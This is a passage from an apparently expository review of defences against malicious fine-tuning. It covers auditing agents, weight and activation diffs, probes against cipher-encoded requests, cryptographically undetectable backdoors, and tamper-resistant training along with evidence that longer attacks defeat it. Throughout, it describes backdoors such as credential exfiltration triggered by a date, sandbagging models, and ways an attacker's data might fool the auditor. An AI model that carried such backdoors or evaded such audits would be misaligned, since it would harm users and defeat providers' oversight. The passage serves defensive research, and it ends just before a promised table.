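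A single audit with these two tools took about 24 steps and several minutes, and cost about $1. The average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120, so eleven audits would cost less than a tenth of the job, though the benchmarks and summaries add to that cost. For a customer with a very small dataset, the audit could easily cost more than the training.

Detection also depends on which model does the auditing. With the same two tools and a 1% false positive rate, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% of attacks and Claude Sonnet 4 detected 20.3%. Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model, rarely gave harmless jobs high scores, but it failed to bring out the harmful behaviour of the attacked models. Egler and colleagues used Sonnet 4 because the safeguards on Anthropic's stronger Opus 4 made it refuse some of the material. A provider may therefore need an auditor with fewer restrictions than the models it sells.

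All these models are now old. A current one would probably be better at recognising a suspicious pattern and testing it. It might also be better at breaking harmless models, which could raise the false positive rate along with the detection rate.

An attacker who knows about the audit can design the dataset to evade it. Egler and colleagues tried to distract their auditor and failed, but they expect that a sophisticated attacker might succeed. They also warn that an attacker could use data the auditor cannot understand, or text that persuades it the fine-tuning job is harmless. A few failed attempts by the auditor's own designers are only weak evidence of robustness.

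### What the auditor has to guess

The auditor combines dataset-level and model-level checks by looking for a pattern across many training examples and then testing what the pattern does to the model. Neither check works well alone. When the auditor could only query the two models, it caught 1.4% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, because it had no information pointing to the attacker's code or instruction. When it had only the dataset, it caught 23.1% but could not test the patterns it found on the model.

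An audit that finds harmful behaviour provides evidence that a statistical test on the dataset cannot. If the tuned model gives bomb-making instructions and the base model refuses under the same conditions, the provider has the harmful answer as evidence and does not need a reference for normal data. An audit that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, because the auditor may have tried the wrong conditions.

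The hardest attack to detect in the study used lists of numbers from a misaligned teacher model, as in the work on subliminal learning. The numbers gave the auditor almost no evidence. In one audit, 4.33% of the tuned model's answers on the benchmark were harmful, slightly fewer than the base model's 5.33%. The auditor still gave the job a 6, partly because it suspected that prompts in the format of the training data might get around the model's refusals. This suspicion was reasonable, but it was based on the format alone, and the score was below the threshold of 9.

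All eight attacks produce an answer that a grader can recognise as harmful, once the auditor has found the right conditions and, if necessary, decoded the answer. The collection does not include the attack by Davies and colleagues, in which the later exchanges are harmless too. Nothing in the individual answers would raise their score on a harmfulness benchmark, so to catch that attack an auditor would have to work out that a customer could learn something dangerous from the model's choice among ordinary answers.

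### Searching without the dataset

Later work has looked for hidden behaviour without using the training data, which would help when privacy terms limit access to the data or when the data reveals nothing. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) looked for poisoned models that insert an attacker's chosen content, such as a name or a sentence, whenever they perform one particular task. It compared the tuned model with the base model on a fixed list of 141 tasks.

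For each task, the base model begins an answer, and both models then give probabilities for the next token at every position in that text. The method measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q)$$

Here p and q are the two models' probabilities for the next token, and m is their average. The divergence is zero if the models' probabilities are identical and log 2, about 0.69, if they have no possible tokens in common. The method averages the divergence over all positions and prompts and picks the three tasks where it is largest. It then samples answers to those tasks from both models. If some wording appears in at least 60% of the tuned model's answers and in none of the base model's, the method reports the tuned model as poisoned.

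Sun and colleagues trained 108 poisoned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In 53 of them, the planted content appeared in at least 60% of answers to the target task. The method identified the right task in 45 of these and wrongly flagged 1 of 30 clean models. But when they removed the target task from the list, 100 of the 108 poisoned models passed as clean.

Running the search for repeated wording on all 141 tasks did not solve the problem. Sun and colleagues found that it flagged 21 of the 30 clean models, because harmless fine-tuning also introduces new phrases. More varied training data also made the target harder to find. With harmless data from 40 or 100 tasks instead of 20, the method correctly identified at most 2 of 12 poisoned models, down from 8. Listing ten suspicious tasks instead of three brought this back to 8, but required 3.3 times as much answer generation.

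The method would probably miss most fine-tuning attacks on refusals. A model that has stopped refusing gives different harmful answers to different requests, so there may be no repeated phrase to find.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) makes hidden behaviour easier to trigger by training 3–25% of a model's parameters a little further on a given behaviour. Models with a hidden tendency towards that behaviour then show it more readily than models without one, so an auditor needs fewer prompts but still has to suspect the right behaviour.

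Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained models to describe what they had learned. They started with one base model, M, and made hundreds of tuned versions with known behaviours, such as downplaying fire risks. They then trained a single LoRA correction, A, that they could add to any of these versions. The main training loss is

$$L(A)=-E\,\log p_{M+\Delta_i+A}(y\mid x)$$

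where Δᵢ is the change that gave version i its behaviour, x is a general question such as whether the model has any unusual habits, and y is a correct description of the behaviour. Because A is the same for every version, it has to draw out what each version has learned. A further round of training rewarded accurate descriptions over invented ones.

Shenoy and colleagues tested A on nine models that answered harmful requests when they were encoded and otherwise behaved normally. Another program condensed the models' descriptions of themselves into five guesses. At least one guess was right in 57.8% of runs, and seven of the nine models were caught at least once. The descriptions mentioned the loss of refusals but not the code. The auditor therefore did not need to know or guess the code, whereas Egler and colleagues' agent first had to learn it from the dataset.

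On the AuditBench models, an agent using A succeeded in 59% of runs. The next-best tool reached 53% in the same comparison, although Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for their own best tool.

The approach suits a fine-tuning provider, which has one base model and many customers, because training A takes a lot of compute but applying it to another tuned model takes little. In tests on Qwen3 models, accuracy on new behaviours similar to those in training rose from 37.7% with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% with 14 billion, so the approach might work better still on the much larger models that providers sell.

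Its main weakness is false alarms. Shenoy and colleagues found that models without the trained behaviours tend to describe one anyway, usually something from A's training set. The 57.8% was also measured only on attacked models, so it is not comparable with the auditing agent's 56.2%, which came with a 1% false positive rate. Before using such descriptions to reject jobs, a provider would have to measure how often honest customers' models falsely report harmful behaviours.

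## Inspecting the weights and activations of the tuned model

An auditor who only prompts a tuned model has to find the prompts on which it misbehaves. A provider can also inspect the model's internals, so it can look for signs of an attack without knowing those prompts. It can compare the weights, which stay fixed after training, with those of the base model. It can also read the activations, the numbers the model computes for each text it processes.

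### How far the weights have moved

Every fine-tuning job changes the weights, so a change alone isn't evidence of an attack. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, therefore compared backdoored programming agents with harmless control models. Once the date in their instructions reached 2026, the backdoored agents also sent the user's credentials to an outside address on at least 99.6% of requests, without mentioning it in their replies. The controls were trained in the same way on the same conversations, but without the poisoned copies.

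The audit uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. For one weight matrix it is

$$D=\max_x\,|F_{\text{tuned}}(x)-F_{\text{base}}(x)|$$

where F(x) is the share of the matrix's weights that are no larger than x. If 50.00% of the base model's weights lie below zero and 50.67% of the tuned model's do, the gap at zero is 0.0067. The audit takes the largest gap over all the matrices. It also runs the models on 500 prompts without the trigger and uses a KL divergence to measure how far their activations have shifted from the base model's.

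| Model | Largest KS gap: control → backdoored | Ratio | Ratio after equal training steps | Ratio of activation shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 → 0.0067 | 2.20 | 1.95 | 1.04 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 → 0.0410 | 1.46 | 1.25 | 1.20 |

Pallakonda and colleagues suggest flagging a model if the weight ratio exceeds 1.3 or the activation ratio exceeds 1.15. But the backdoored models had trained for about twice as many steps as the controls. When the number of steps is equal, the weight threshold catches only the smaller backdoored model and the activation threshold only the larger one. The thresholds come from the same few models they separate, with a single control run for each size, so nobody knows how much the ratios vary between harmless runs.

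A fine-tuning provider knows the exact training procedure, which an outside auditor may not, but it has no clean version of a malicious customer's dataset to train a control on. If it compares against other customers' jobs instead, it faces the same problem as with tests on datasets, because honest jobs also differ in how far they move the weights. The KS statistic also ignores the position of each weight. It is zero for two matrices that contain the same numbers in a different order, so it shows little about what the model has learned.

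In the same study, a behavioural test separated the backdoored models from the controls more clearly. When the models answered ordinary prompts with very high randomness, the backdoored ones made the hidden call 2% to 4% of the time, and the controls never did in 12,000 trials. However, the researchers already knew which malicious command to look for.

### Turning weight changes into words

The directions in which the weights moved are more informative than the distance. A method called Watch the Weights subtracts each base matrix from the tuned one and computes the top singular vectors of the difference, which are the directions in which training most changed what a layer contributes. While the model is in use, the method flags prompts whose activations point unusually strongly along these directions. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) reports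 that in earlier tests the method stopped up to 100% of requests that contained a trigger, with a false positive rate below 1%.

Petrowitsch and colleagues translated such directions into words. For a direction v at layer ℓ, they compute a score for every token in the vocabulary:

$$\text{scores}=W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\,v)$$

The matrix J_ℓ approximates the average effect of all later layers, and W_U is the model's output matrix, which turns activations into token scores. If a model has a hidden tendency to mention whales, "whale" should rank near the top of these scores.

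The tests used several backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, including ones that made it give a fixed reply, favour a topic, express a negative view of one person or comply with harmful requests. In half of the 12 settings, the researchers had also trained the model to behave like the base model whenever the trigger was absent. The best weight-based method ranked a word that pointed to the backdoor among its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. Methods that compare activations or output probabilities on ordinary text did well in the six settings without this extra training but much worse in the six with it. Two other changes hid backdoors from the weight-based methods but not from the rest, so no method worked against every evasion.

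Those evasions all require control over the training procedure or the weights. A customer who only uploads data doesn't have that control, so the results on unmodified backdoors are more relevant to a fine-tuning service.

Even so, the ranking is a way to compare methods, and a provider couldn't use it directly as a detector because someone has to choose in advance which word would reveal the backdoor. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts with normal answers. When a backdoor made a LoRA-tuned model comply with harmful requests, refusal words ranked high, which looked like a successful detection, but the control showed that it wasn't. This result is discouraging because fine-tuning services usually use LoRA, and the main worry is that tuned models will stop refusing harmful requests.

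### Traces in the activations

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared the two models' activations on text that had nothing to do with the training data. They took N = 10,000 passages of ordinary text and, for each of the first five token positions j, averaged the difference at the middle layer:

$$\bar\delta_j=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h^{\text{tuned}}_j(x_i)-h^{\text{base}}_j(x_i)\big)$$

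Here h_j(xᵢ) is the list of activations at position j of passage xᵢ. One way to interpret the average is to insert it into a prompt designed to make the model name the word it stands for. Another is to add a multiple of it to the tuned model's activations while the model writes, which exaggerates what the model learned in training. With this addition, a model trained on false facts about cakes answered a harmless chat request with a baking method.

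The study covered 33 tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent received the activation results, could ask the base and tuned models five questions, and then had to describe the purpose of the fine-tuning. It identified the broad purpose of 91% of the models, and of 82% when it could ask no questions. An agent without the activation results identified the broad purpose of 39%, even with 50 questions.

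One of the models came from the work on subliminal learning and had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers. The activation differences pointed to cats, and the agent identified the preference without asking any questions. This is only one model with a harmless trait, but an activation check can apparently find traits that no one would find by reading the dataset.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting. If every training example shares a theme, the model can lower its loss by keeping that theme active all the time. When they removed the trace from the activations, the models did worse on the training data, and two of the three tested did better on ordinary text.

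The traces are much weaker when the training data is more varied. Adding one unrelated passage for every ten training examples reduced them substantially, and with equal amounts of both, the agents could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the training. Broad training for chat left few or no traces, so a provider can't treat their absence as a sign of safety. More realistic cases can also be hard. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes an exercise in which auditors had to identify which two of five models deliberately underperformed, and they classified only one of the five correctly.

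Other methods give more detailed readings. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) amplifies the difference between the two models' output probabilities while the tuned model writes, and recovers exact names and numbers from the training documents. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses sentences to describe activation differences. For most of the models that had learned to hide a secret word, these sentences named the word. The method has not yet been shown to work for broad or unknown training purposes.

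These readings mostly show what subject a model learned about, which the provider usually knows already from the dataset. Training on an honest customer's narrow task also leaves traces as clear as an attacker's. A mismatch between the traces and the dataset would be more useful evidence, such as a strong trace of cats in a model whose data contains only numbers.

### Probes that monitor every request

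A probe uses activations to judge individual requests while the model is in use. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* tested linear probes on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The probe takes the activations h(x) at the last token of a request x, at layer 32 of 80, and computes an estimated probability of harm. The standard form is

$$p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h(x)+b)}}$$

Training the probe sets the weights w, one for each of the 8,192 activations, and the constant b. The provider blocks or reviews requests for which p exceeds a threshold. The model computes h(x) anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

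Every customer's job produces a new model, so a provider needs a probe that works on models it was not trained on. The researchers therefore trained a single probe on activations from eight tuned models. Four came from harmless jobs and four from attacks that had taught the model to answer harmful requests written in a code.

They evaluated the probe on a benchmark they built for the purpose, the Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness benchmark (CIFR). It includes six harmless fine-tuning jobs, which cover general conversation, questions about proteins, and imitation of other models' answers, and seven attacks, each with its own code. Four of these codes were in the probe's training data, two were variants of codes in that data, and the last belonged to a different family. No test request appeared in training in the same code.

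The table compares the probe with three other monitors. The last column gives each monitor's worst result on models from harmless jobs.

| Monitor | Harmful coded requests detected, average over attacks | Worst attack | Lowest accuracy on harmless jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 99.4% | 96.8% | 99.6% |
| Tuned model judging its own input | 96.4% | 87.4% | 86.0% |
| Unmodified Claude model | 89.5% | 45.8% | 83.0% |
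| OpenAI's moderation filter | under 0.1% | 0% | 65.9% |

The probe did worst on a variant of a familiar code, and it detected 99.5% of requests in the unfamiliar family. Both language models had examples of coded messages and instructions to watch for them, yet each missed many requests in at least one code.

The last column mixes ordinary requests with openly harmful ones, so it doesn't give the false positive rate directly. The researchers describe the probe's false positive rates as low to moderate. Even a rate of 0.4% would mean 4,000 false alarms in a million ordinary requests.

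The benchmark also leaves some doubt about what the probe detects. For the attacked models, the researchers tested only harmful encoded requests and did not define harmless use. A probe that flagged every encoded request, harmful or not, would have scored just as well. Probes trained only on plain text did poorly on encoded requests, but improved dramatically when one family of codes was added to their training. The probe may have learned to recognise harm in any code, as the researchers suggest, or it may have learned to recognise codes. Which of these it learned matters less for a provider whose honest customers never send encoded requests.

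The researchers also examined how many directions in the activations distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They fitted a probe, removed the direction it used from the activations, fitted a new probe to what remained, and repeated this 500 times. They scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. The score stayed close to 1 for about 100 directions and remained above 0.5, the score for guessing, until about 300. When the researchers added such directions to the model's activations, it complied with a harmful test request, while its answer to a harmless one hardly changed. This suggests that the directions affect the model's behaviour as well as correlate with it.

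A single probe could miss harm that appears along a direction it doesn't use, but a provider can run many probes, and an attacker would then have to hide the signal from all of them. The researchers did not test attacks designed to evade the probe, so it is unknown how difficult that would be.

They also did not test the attack by Davies and colleagues, and nobody appears to have published such a test since. The activations might reveal the attack, but a probe must be trained on labelled examples, and no single exchange in this attack can be labelled "harmful". The provider would probably have to label whole models instead, by fine-tuning some with the attack and others on honest data. The probe would then have to distinguish an attacker's models from those of customers with unusual but honest tasks.

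### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

Every method described so far looks for particular signs, which some attacks may not leave. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some kinds of model no efficient check can find a backdoor, even with full access to the weights. In the paper, the attacker is a company that trains a model for a client, such as a bank that wants to automate loan decisions. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by altering the application very slightly.

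Let h be an honestly trained model and h̃ a backdoored one. The backdoor is white-box undetectable if, for every efficient test T that receives the complete model, the difference

$$|\Pr[T(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[T(h)=1]|$$

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial as the problem grows. This difference is the test's detection rate minus its false positive rate, as in the coin-flip example, but here the limit applies only to tests with feasible running times. In the weaker, black-box version, the test can only send inputs to the model and see the outputs.

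The first theorem assumes, like most of cryptography, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Under this assumption, an attacker can plant a black-box undetectable backdoor in a model trained by any method. Nobody without the key can find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, so querying the model won't reveal the backdoor. However, someone who inspects the weights might notice the components added for it.

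The second theorem covers inspection of the weights, but only for very simple models of the form

$$h(x)=\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

Honest training draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and learns only the weights wᵢ. The malicious company follows the same procedure with the client's data and tampers only with the source of random numbers. The altered numbers form a regular pattern along a secret direction, but look like random noise to anyone who doesn't know that direction. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an efficient test for this pattern would solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe to be hard. They gave a similar construction for another simple type of network, under a different assumption.

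In a fine-tuning service, by contrast, the provider does the training and draws the random numbers, while the customer, whom the provider distrusts, supplies the data, so the proof doesn't apply to the customer. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors made by poisoning data would probably be detectable, because known statistical defences find traces of them, but they did not prove this.

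In May 2026, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues extended the idea to modern image classifiers in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*. They altered the weights of two trained networks, ResNet18 and a Vision Transformer, and tested 16 combinations of network, dataset and target. The altered networks assigned images with the trigger to the attacker's chosen class 85% to 100% of the time. None of the defences they tried removed the backdoor without also making the model unusable. Neural Cleanse, a well-known detection tool, found none of the backdoors.

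Eggen and colleagues conjecture that the change to the weights is undetectable in practice, but have no proof. Some of the attack's success was not due to the backdoor, since in one combination the altered images already fooled the clean model 96% of the time. More importantly, they assume the defender has no clean version of the model, but a fine-tuning provider always has the base model. They also assume the attacker can edit the weights directly, which the customer of a hosted service can't do.

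### What a customer can hide with data alone

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (October 2026), Kaneko asked whether an attacker could achieve cryptographic secrecy just by choosing training data. The paper concerns the rule V that decides whether an input is a trigger, with V(x) = 1 for triggers and 0 for all other inputs. A defender would like to recover this rule, because blocking known triggers is little use if the attacker can keep producing new ones.

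The theorem has three sets of conditions. The first concerns the attack. Information about V reaches the training only through the labels of a sample

$$S=\{(x_i,V(x_i))\}_{i=1}^{m}$$

whose inputs xᵢ are independent draws from some distribution. The attacker may choose that distribution with knowledge of V, but it has to be the one on which the attack's success is later measured. The model's architecture, starting weights, training settings and random numbers must not depend on V. The second set concerns the defender, who has the weights, sees everything the model receives in use, and knows the training procedure. The model also has to evaluate V by itself, without calling an outside program. Third, the defender has at least as many labelled inputs from the same distribution as the attacker used.

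Kaneko proved that no rule V can then have both of the following properties, for any fixed error rate ε below one half:

- An efficient training procedure installs V from a polynomial number of examples, with error rates of at most ε on triggers and on other inputs, and succeeds with probability close to one.
- Every efficient defender with a polynomial number of labelled examples has only a negligible chance of finding a rule that disagrees with V on at most a share ε of inputs.

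The proof is short. Let B(M, x) be 1 if model M gives the backdoor's reply to input x, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$h_S(x)=B(\mathrm{Train}(S),x)$$

is itself a rule learned from the sample S, and its error is at most the larger of the attack's two error rates. A defender with an equally large sample can run the same training and get an equally good rule. So if a rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it through examples either.

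The experiments used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and triggers defined on lists of 16 numbers. In the easy version, the rule depended on one secret position in the list. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attackers' models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' reconstructions reached 85% to 93%. In the hard version, the rule combined all 16 numbers with secret weights. Both sides then stayed at chance, about 50%, although the attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples. Lists of 16 numbers are too short for real cryptographic security, so the hard version mainly shows that ordinary training fails on such rules.

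A fine-tuning provider easily meets the conditions on access, since it runs the training and keeps the weights. The condition on labelled triggers is harder to meet, because a provider that has thousands of them already knows that an attack took place. Kaneko also tried to get labels by searching the backdoored model for likely triggers. This worked when a trigger consisted of a few strings that had to appear together, but mostly failed within 10,000 examples when the trigger required ten strings. The search also relied on knowing the backdoor's exact reply, and a model that has only lost its refusals has no fixed reply.

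The theorem also doesn't cover malicious customers who optimise their training inputs against a secret key. A training answer in a fine-tuning job can be pages long and may convey more about the rule than a yes-or-no label.

The recovered rule has limited use. In the proof, it is another trained model with a check on its output, and it can recognise a trigger that someone shows it but need not help anyone find one. A provider could get much the same result by running the tuned model on a request and checking whether the answer is harmful. Kaneko says that the theorem concerns reconstruction, and that detecting a backdoor and removing it are separate problems. Attackers who control only labels therefore lose one kind of cryptographic secrecy, but the theorem does not show that a provider can find their backdoors.

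### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Even if some backdoors are impossible to detect, a defender might be able to remove them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

Their approach builds on a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program is meant to add numbers modulo n (keeping only the remainder after division by n) but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results. With n = 10, x = 3, y = 4 and u = 8, the program should return 1 and 6, which add up to 7. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). The majority answer from 101 repetitions with new random values of u is then right about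 99% of the time for any x and y, without the user learning which inputs the program gets wrong.

The same idea works for a model that predicts a number, such as a price, from n measurements, if the true relationship is close to linear. An attacker may have corrupted the prediction for a particular input, so the defender queries the model at two random points on a straight line through that input and extends the line between the two answers to estimate the correct prediction. A backdoor that affects few inputs will rarely affect random points, and taking the median of several such estimates removes the occasional bad one. However, to guarantee an error of at most δ, the basic method needs a model that is accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. With 100 measurements, the model's error on those inputs must be at least 2,000 times smaller than δ.

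Goldwasser and colleagues also proved results for relationships close to polynomials and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. In each case, the cleaned predictions are nearly the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor.

The guarantees have two conditions. First, the model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest number of random test cases. Second, the correct answers must follow one of these simple patterns, and the attacker must have no control over them. Goldwasser and colleagues call the second condition the method's only security assumption, because they assume nothing about how the attacker built the model.

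Nobody has shown that good answers to questions in ordinary language follow such a pattern. In a fine-tuning service, a malicious customer also writes the examples that define a correct answer. Finally, the method restores accuracy, which does not by itself stop a model from giving accurate instructions for making a weapon.

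## Base models that resist harmful training or lack dangerous knowledge

A provider can also prepare the base model once, before any customer fine-tunes it. One method is tamper resistance, which means training the model so that later harmful fine-tuning fails or ruins it. The other is to leave dangerous material out of the original training data, so that the model has little dangerous knowledge to share even if an attacker removes its refusals.

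Researchers developed most tamper-resistance methods for open-weight models, which developers can't control after release. A method that worked on these models would also protect a fine-tuning service at no extra cost per customer, as long as honest customers could still train the model.

### Four kinds of training loss

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reviews fifteen such defences, most of them from 2025 or later. An attack succeeds only if the resulting model is both harmful and capable, so a defence can try to prevent either one. Anchoring defences try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Self-destruction defences let the model learn it but try to make the model useless for everything else in the process.

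All fifteen start from the ordinary loss for a safe and useful model:

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta)=L_s(\theta)+L_c(\theta)$$

Here θ is the model's weights, L_s is the loss on refusals of harmful prompts, L_c is the loss on ordinary tasks, and L_h is the loss on harmful answers to harmful prompts. An attacker trains the model to make L_h small. Zloczower and colleagues found that the defences add to the ordinary loss in four ways, which they call templates.

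Vaccine, a method from 2024, is an example of training for stability under bounded changes:

$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L_{\text{align}}(\theta+\delta)+\lambda L_c(\theta)$$

The change δ can affect the model's weights or its activations, Δ is the set of changes the defender considers, and λ sets the extra weight on ordinary tasks. The maximum picks the most damaging change in Δ, so training has to keep the model safe even in that case. Vaccine applies the changes to the activations while it trains the model to refuse. The formula doesn't cover changes outside Δ. For example, if Δ contains all weight changes up to length 1, and each attack step moves the weights by 0.01 in the same direction, the attacker leaves the protected region after 100 steps.

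RepNoise, also from 2024, tries to remove harmful information from the model:

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta)-\beta L_h(\theta)+\alpha R_{\text{purge}}(\theta;D_h)$$

D_h is a collection of harmful questions and answers, and α and β are constants. The minus sign means that training increases L_h. The last term penalises useful structure in the activations that harmful inputs produce, pushing them towards random noise. RepNoise measures their remaining distance from noise with the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that Gretton and colleagues developed for comparing datasets. This should leave little structure for an attacker to build on. But the penalty applies only to the activations that exist when the defender trains the model, and an attacker's training can create new ones.

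A third template has the defender simulate the attack:

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\lambda R(\theta'),\qquad \theta'=\text{SimAttack}(\theta;D_h)$$

SimAttack trains a copy of the model on harmful data, which gives the weights θ′, and R penalises whatever the defender dislikes about the result. In a method called Booster, the simulated attack is a single step of fixed length η in the direction that lowers L_h fastest, and the penalty is the resulting drop in L_h:

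$$R=L_h(\theta)-L_h(\theta')\approx\eta\,\|\nabla L_h(\theta)\|$$

Training flattens the loss on harmful data around the released weights, so that an attacker's first fine-tuning steps have little effect. Antibody prepares its base model in a related way. A similar approach can make the model useless if someone fine-tunes it on harmful data. CTRAP simulates one harmful training step, then trains the resulting model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error message.

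SEAM ties harmful progress directly to a loss of ability. The general form is

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta)+L_{\text{couple}}(\theta;D_h,D_c)$$

where D_c contains ordinary tasks. SEAM's coupling term makes the gradient of the harmful loss, g_h, point away from the gradient of the ordinary loss, g_c. An attack step of size η changes the ordinary loss by about

$$-\eta\,\|g_h\|\,\|g_c\|\cos(g_h,g_c)$$

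If both gradients have length 1, η is 0.1, and the cosine is −0.8, each step raises the ordinary loss by 0.08. SDD, another method of this kind, trains the model to give fluent but irrelevant answers to harmful prompts, so that undoing this behaviour also damages its ability to follow instructions.

In each template, the defender has to assume in advance how far the weights will move, which activations matter, or how many steps the attacker will take. After the model is released, the attacker does not have to stay within those assumptions.

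### What happens when the attacker keeps training

Zloczower and colleagues tested longer training, the simplest way to exceed such limits. They applied six defences to each of four open models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β. Of these defences, Vaccine, VAA and SAM-unlearning train for stability under bounded changes, Booster and CTRAP simulate an attack, and SDD uses coupling. They tested no method that purges harmful information.

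The attack was three epochs of ordinary LoRA training on 9,000 harmful questions and answers. The researchers ran it once for each combination of six defences, four models and three learning rates, making 72 runs. At 21 points in each run, they gave the model 1,000 new harmful prompts and used StrongREJECT to score each answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it was for the harmful request. They also measured general ability with 600 multiple-choice questions from four public tests.

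All 72 defended models were more harmful at the end than at release. The average score rose by 0.372, and individual increases ranged from 0.022 to 0.520.

Comparing defended models with undefended ones is more informative than checking whether harmfulness has increased since release, because the latter counts the smallest of these changes as a failure along with the largest. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model reached 0.528. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first epoch, about when it did in the undefended model, so the defences did not delay it much.

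The clearest exception was VAA on Zephyr. VAA trains the model under small weight changes and emphasises the safety examples that the model handles worst. This model's harmfulness did not exceed 0.069 at any learning rate. However, its ability score at release was only 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr, and it fell to 0.378 during the attack at the highest learning rate. Guessing would score about 0.25 on three of the four tests. Such a model would be of little use to attackers or honest customers.

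Some attacks recovered harmful behaviour but reduced the model's ability. Qwen3 with VAA reached a harmfulness of 0.363 at the highest learning rate and then fell back to 0.241, while its ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255. CTRAP is supposed to make an attacked model collapse, but on Zephyr ability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501, while harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521. With Vaccine on Llama-2, the attack improved the model's ability from 0.451 to 0.537 and raised harmfulness from 0.013 to 0.393.

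The study has some weaknesses. Each run used a single random seed, all the attacks used the same dataset, and the researchers had to adapt SAM-unlearning, a method built to remove knowledge of hazardous biology. They also chose the settings for four of the defences partly by performance on ability questions that they reused in the test. These choices could change individual scores, but probably not the general pattern. The attack was also undemanding because it was not tailored to any of the defences. Earlier durability tests had already found that RepNoise and TAR, a method that simulates many attack steps, could fail when testers changed details such as the random seed.

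### Simulating longer attacks

If defences fail because they simulate short attacks, the defender can try simulating longer ones. PATCHER, the method in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), does this at a manageable cost. It first trains a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ, which the researchers call the attack vector. It then trains the original model for 1,000 steps with the loss

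$$\alpha L(\theta+\delta)+(1-\alpha)L(\theta)$$

where L is the loss on safe answers to harmful prompts and α is 0.5. The model thus learns to answer safely both as it is and with the attack added to its weights. PATCHER repeats the cycle 15 times, which takes 4,500 simulated attack steps. A fresh 300-step attack before each of the 15,000 defence steps would take 4.5 million.

The paper also gives a theoretical reason to simulate longer attacks. Let T_train be the number of simulated steps and T_test the number of steps in the real attack. The gradient that the defender uses differs from the ideal one, which would best preserve safety after the real attack, by a relative error σ. Under certain smoothness assumptions,

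$$\sigma\le\eta\big(M_-T_{\text{test}}+M_+G\,(T_{\text{test}}-T_{\text{train}})\big)+O(\eta^2)$$

Here η is the learning rate, M₋ and M₊ measure how quickly the gradients of the harmful and safe losses change, and G limits the ratio of their sizes. The bound falls as the simulated attack approaches the length of the real one. But the attacker chooses T_test after the defender has fixed T_train, and a longer attack makes both terms larger. The formula also assumes that the attacker uses the same harmful data and learning rate as the simulation. It bounds an error in the defender's training but does not guarantee how the attacked model will behave.

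In the main experiment, the attack trained all the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 maths problems. After ordinary safety training alone, the attacked model gave harmful answers to 56.0% of prompts from AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, compared with 18.2% with PATCHER. On two other sets of prompts, PATCHER reduced the rate from 38.8% to 18.1% and from 58.6% to 26.5%. It also did better than Vaccine, Booster and TAR. PATCHER helped larger models too, though an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with PATCHER still gave harmful answers to 56.4% of the AdvBench prompts.

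The measured benefit of PATCHER depends heavily on which model grades the answers. With Qwen3-Max as the judge, the rates above average 51.1% across the three sets without PATCHER and 20.9% with it, a reduction of 59%. When four other language models graded the answers, the average without PATCHER was between 13.5% and 21.6%, and PATCHER reduced it by only 22% to 27%.

The researchers then tried attacks that differed from the simulated one. The table shows the average share of harmful answers across the three prompt sets, with Qwen3-Max as the judge.

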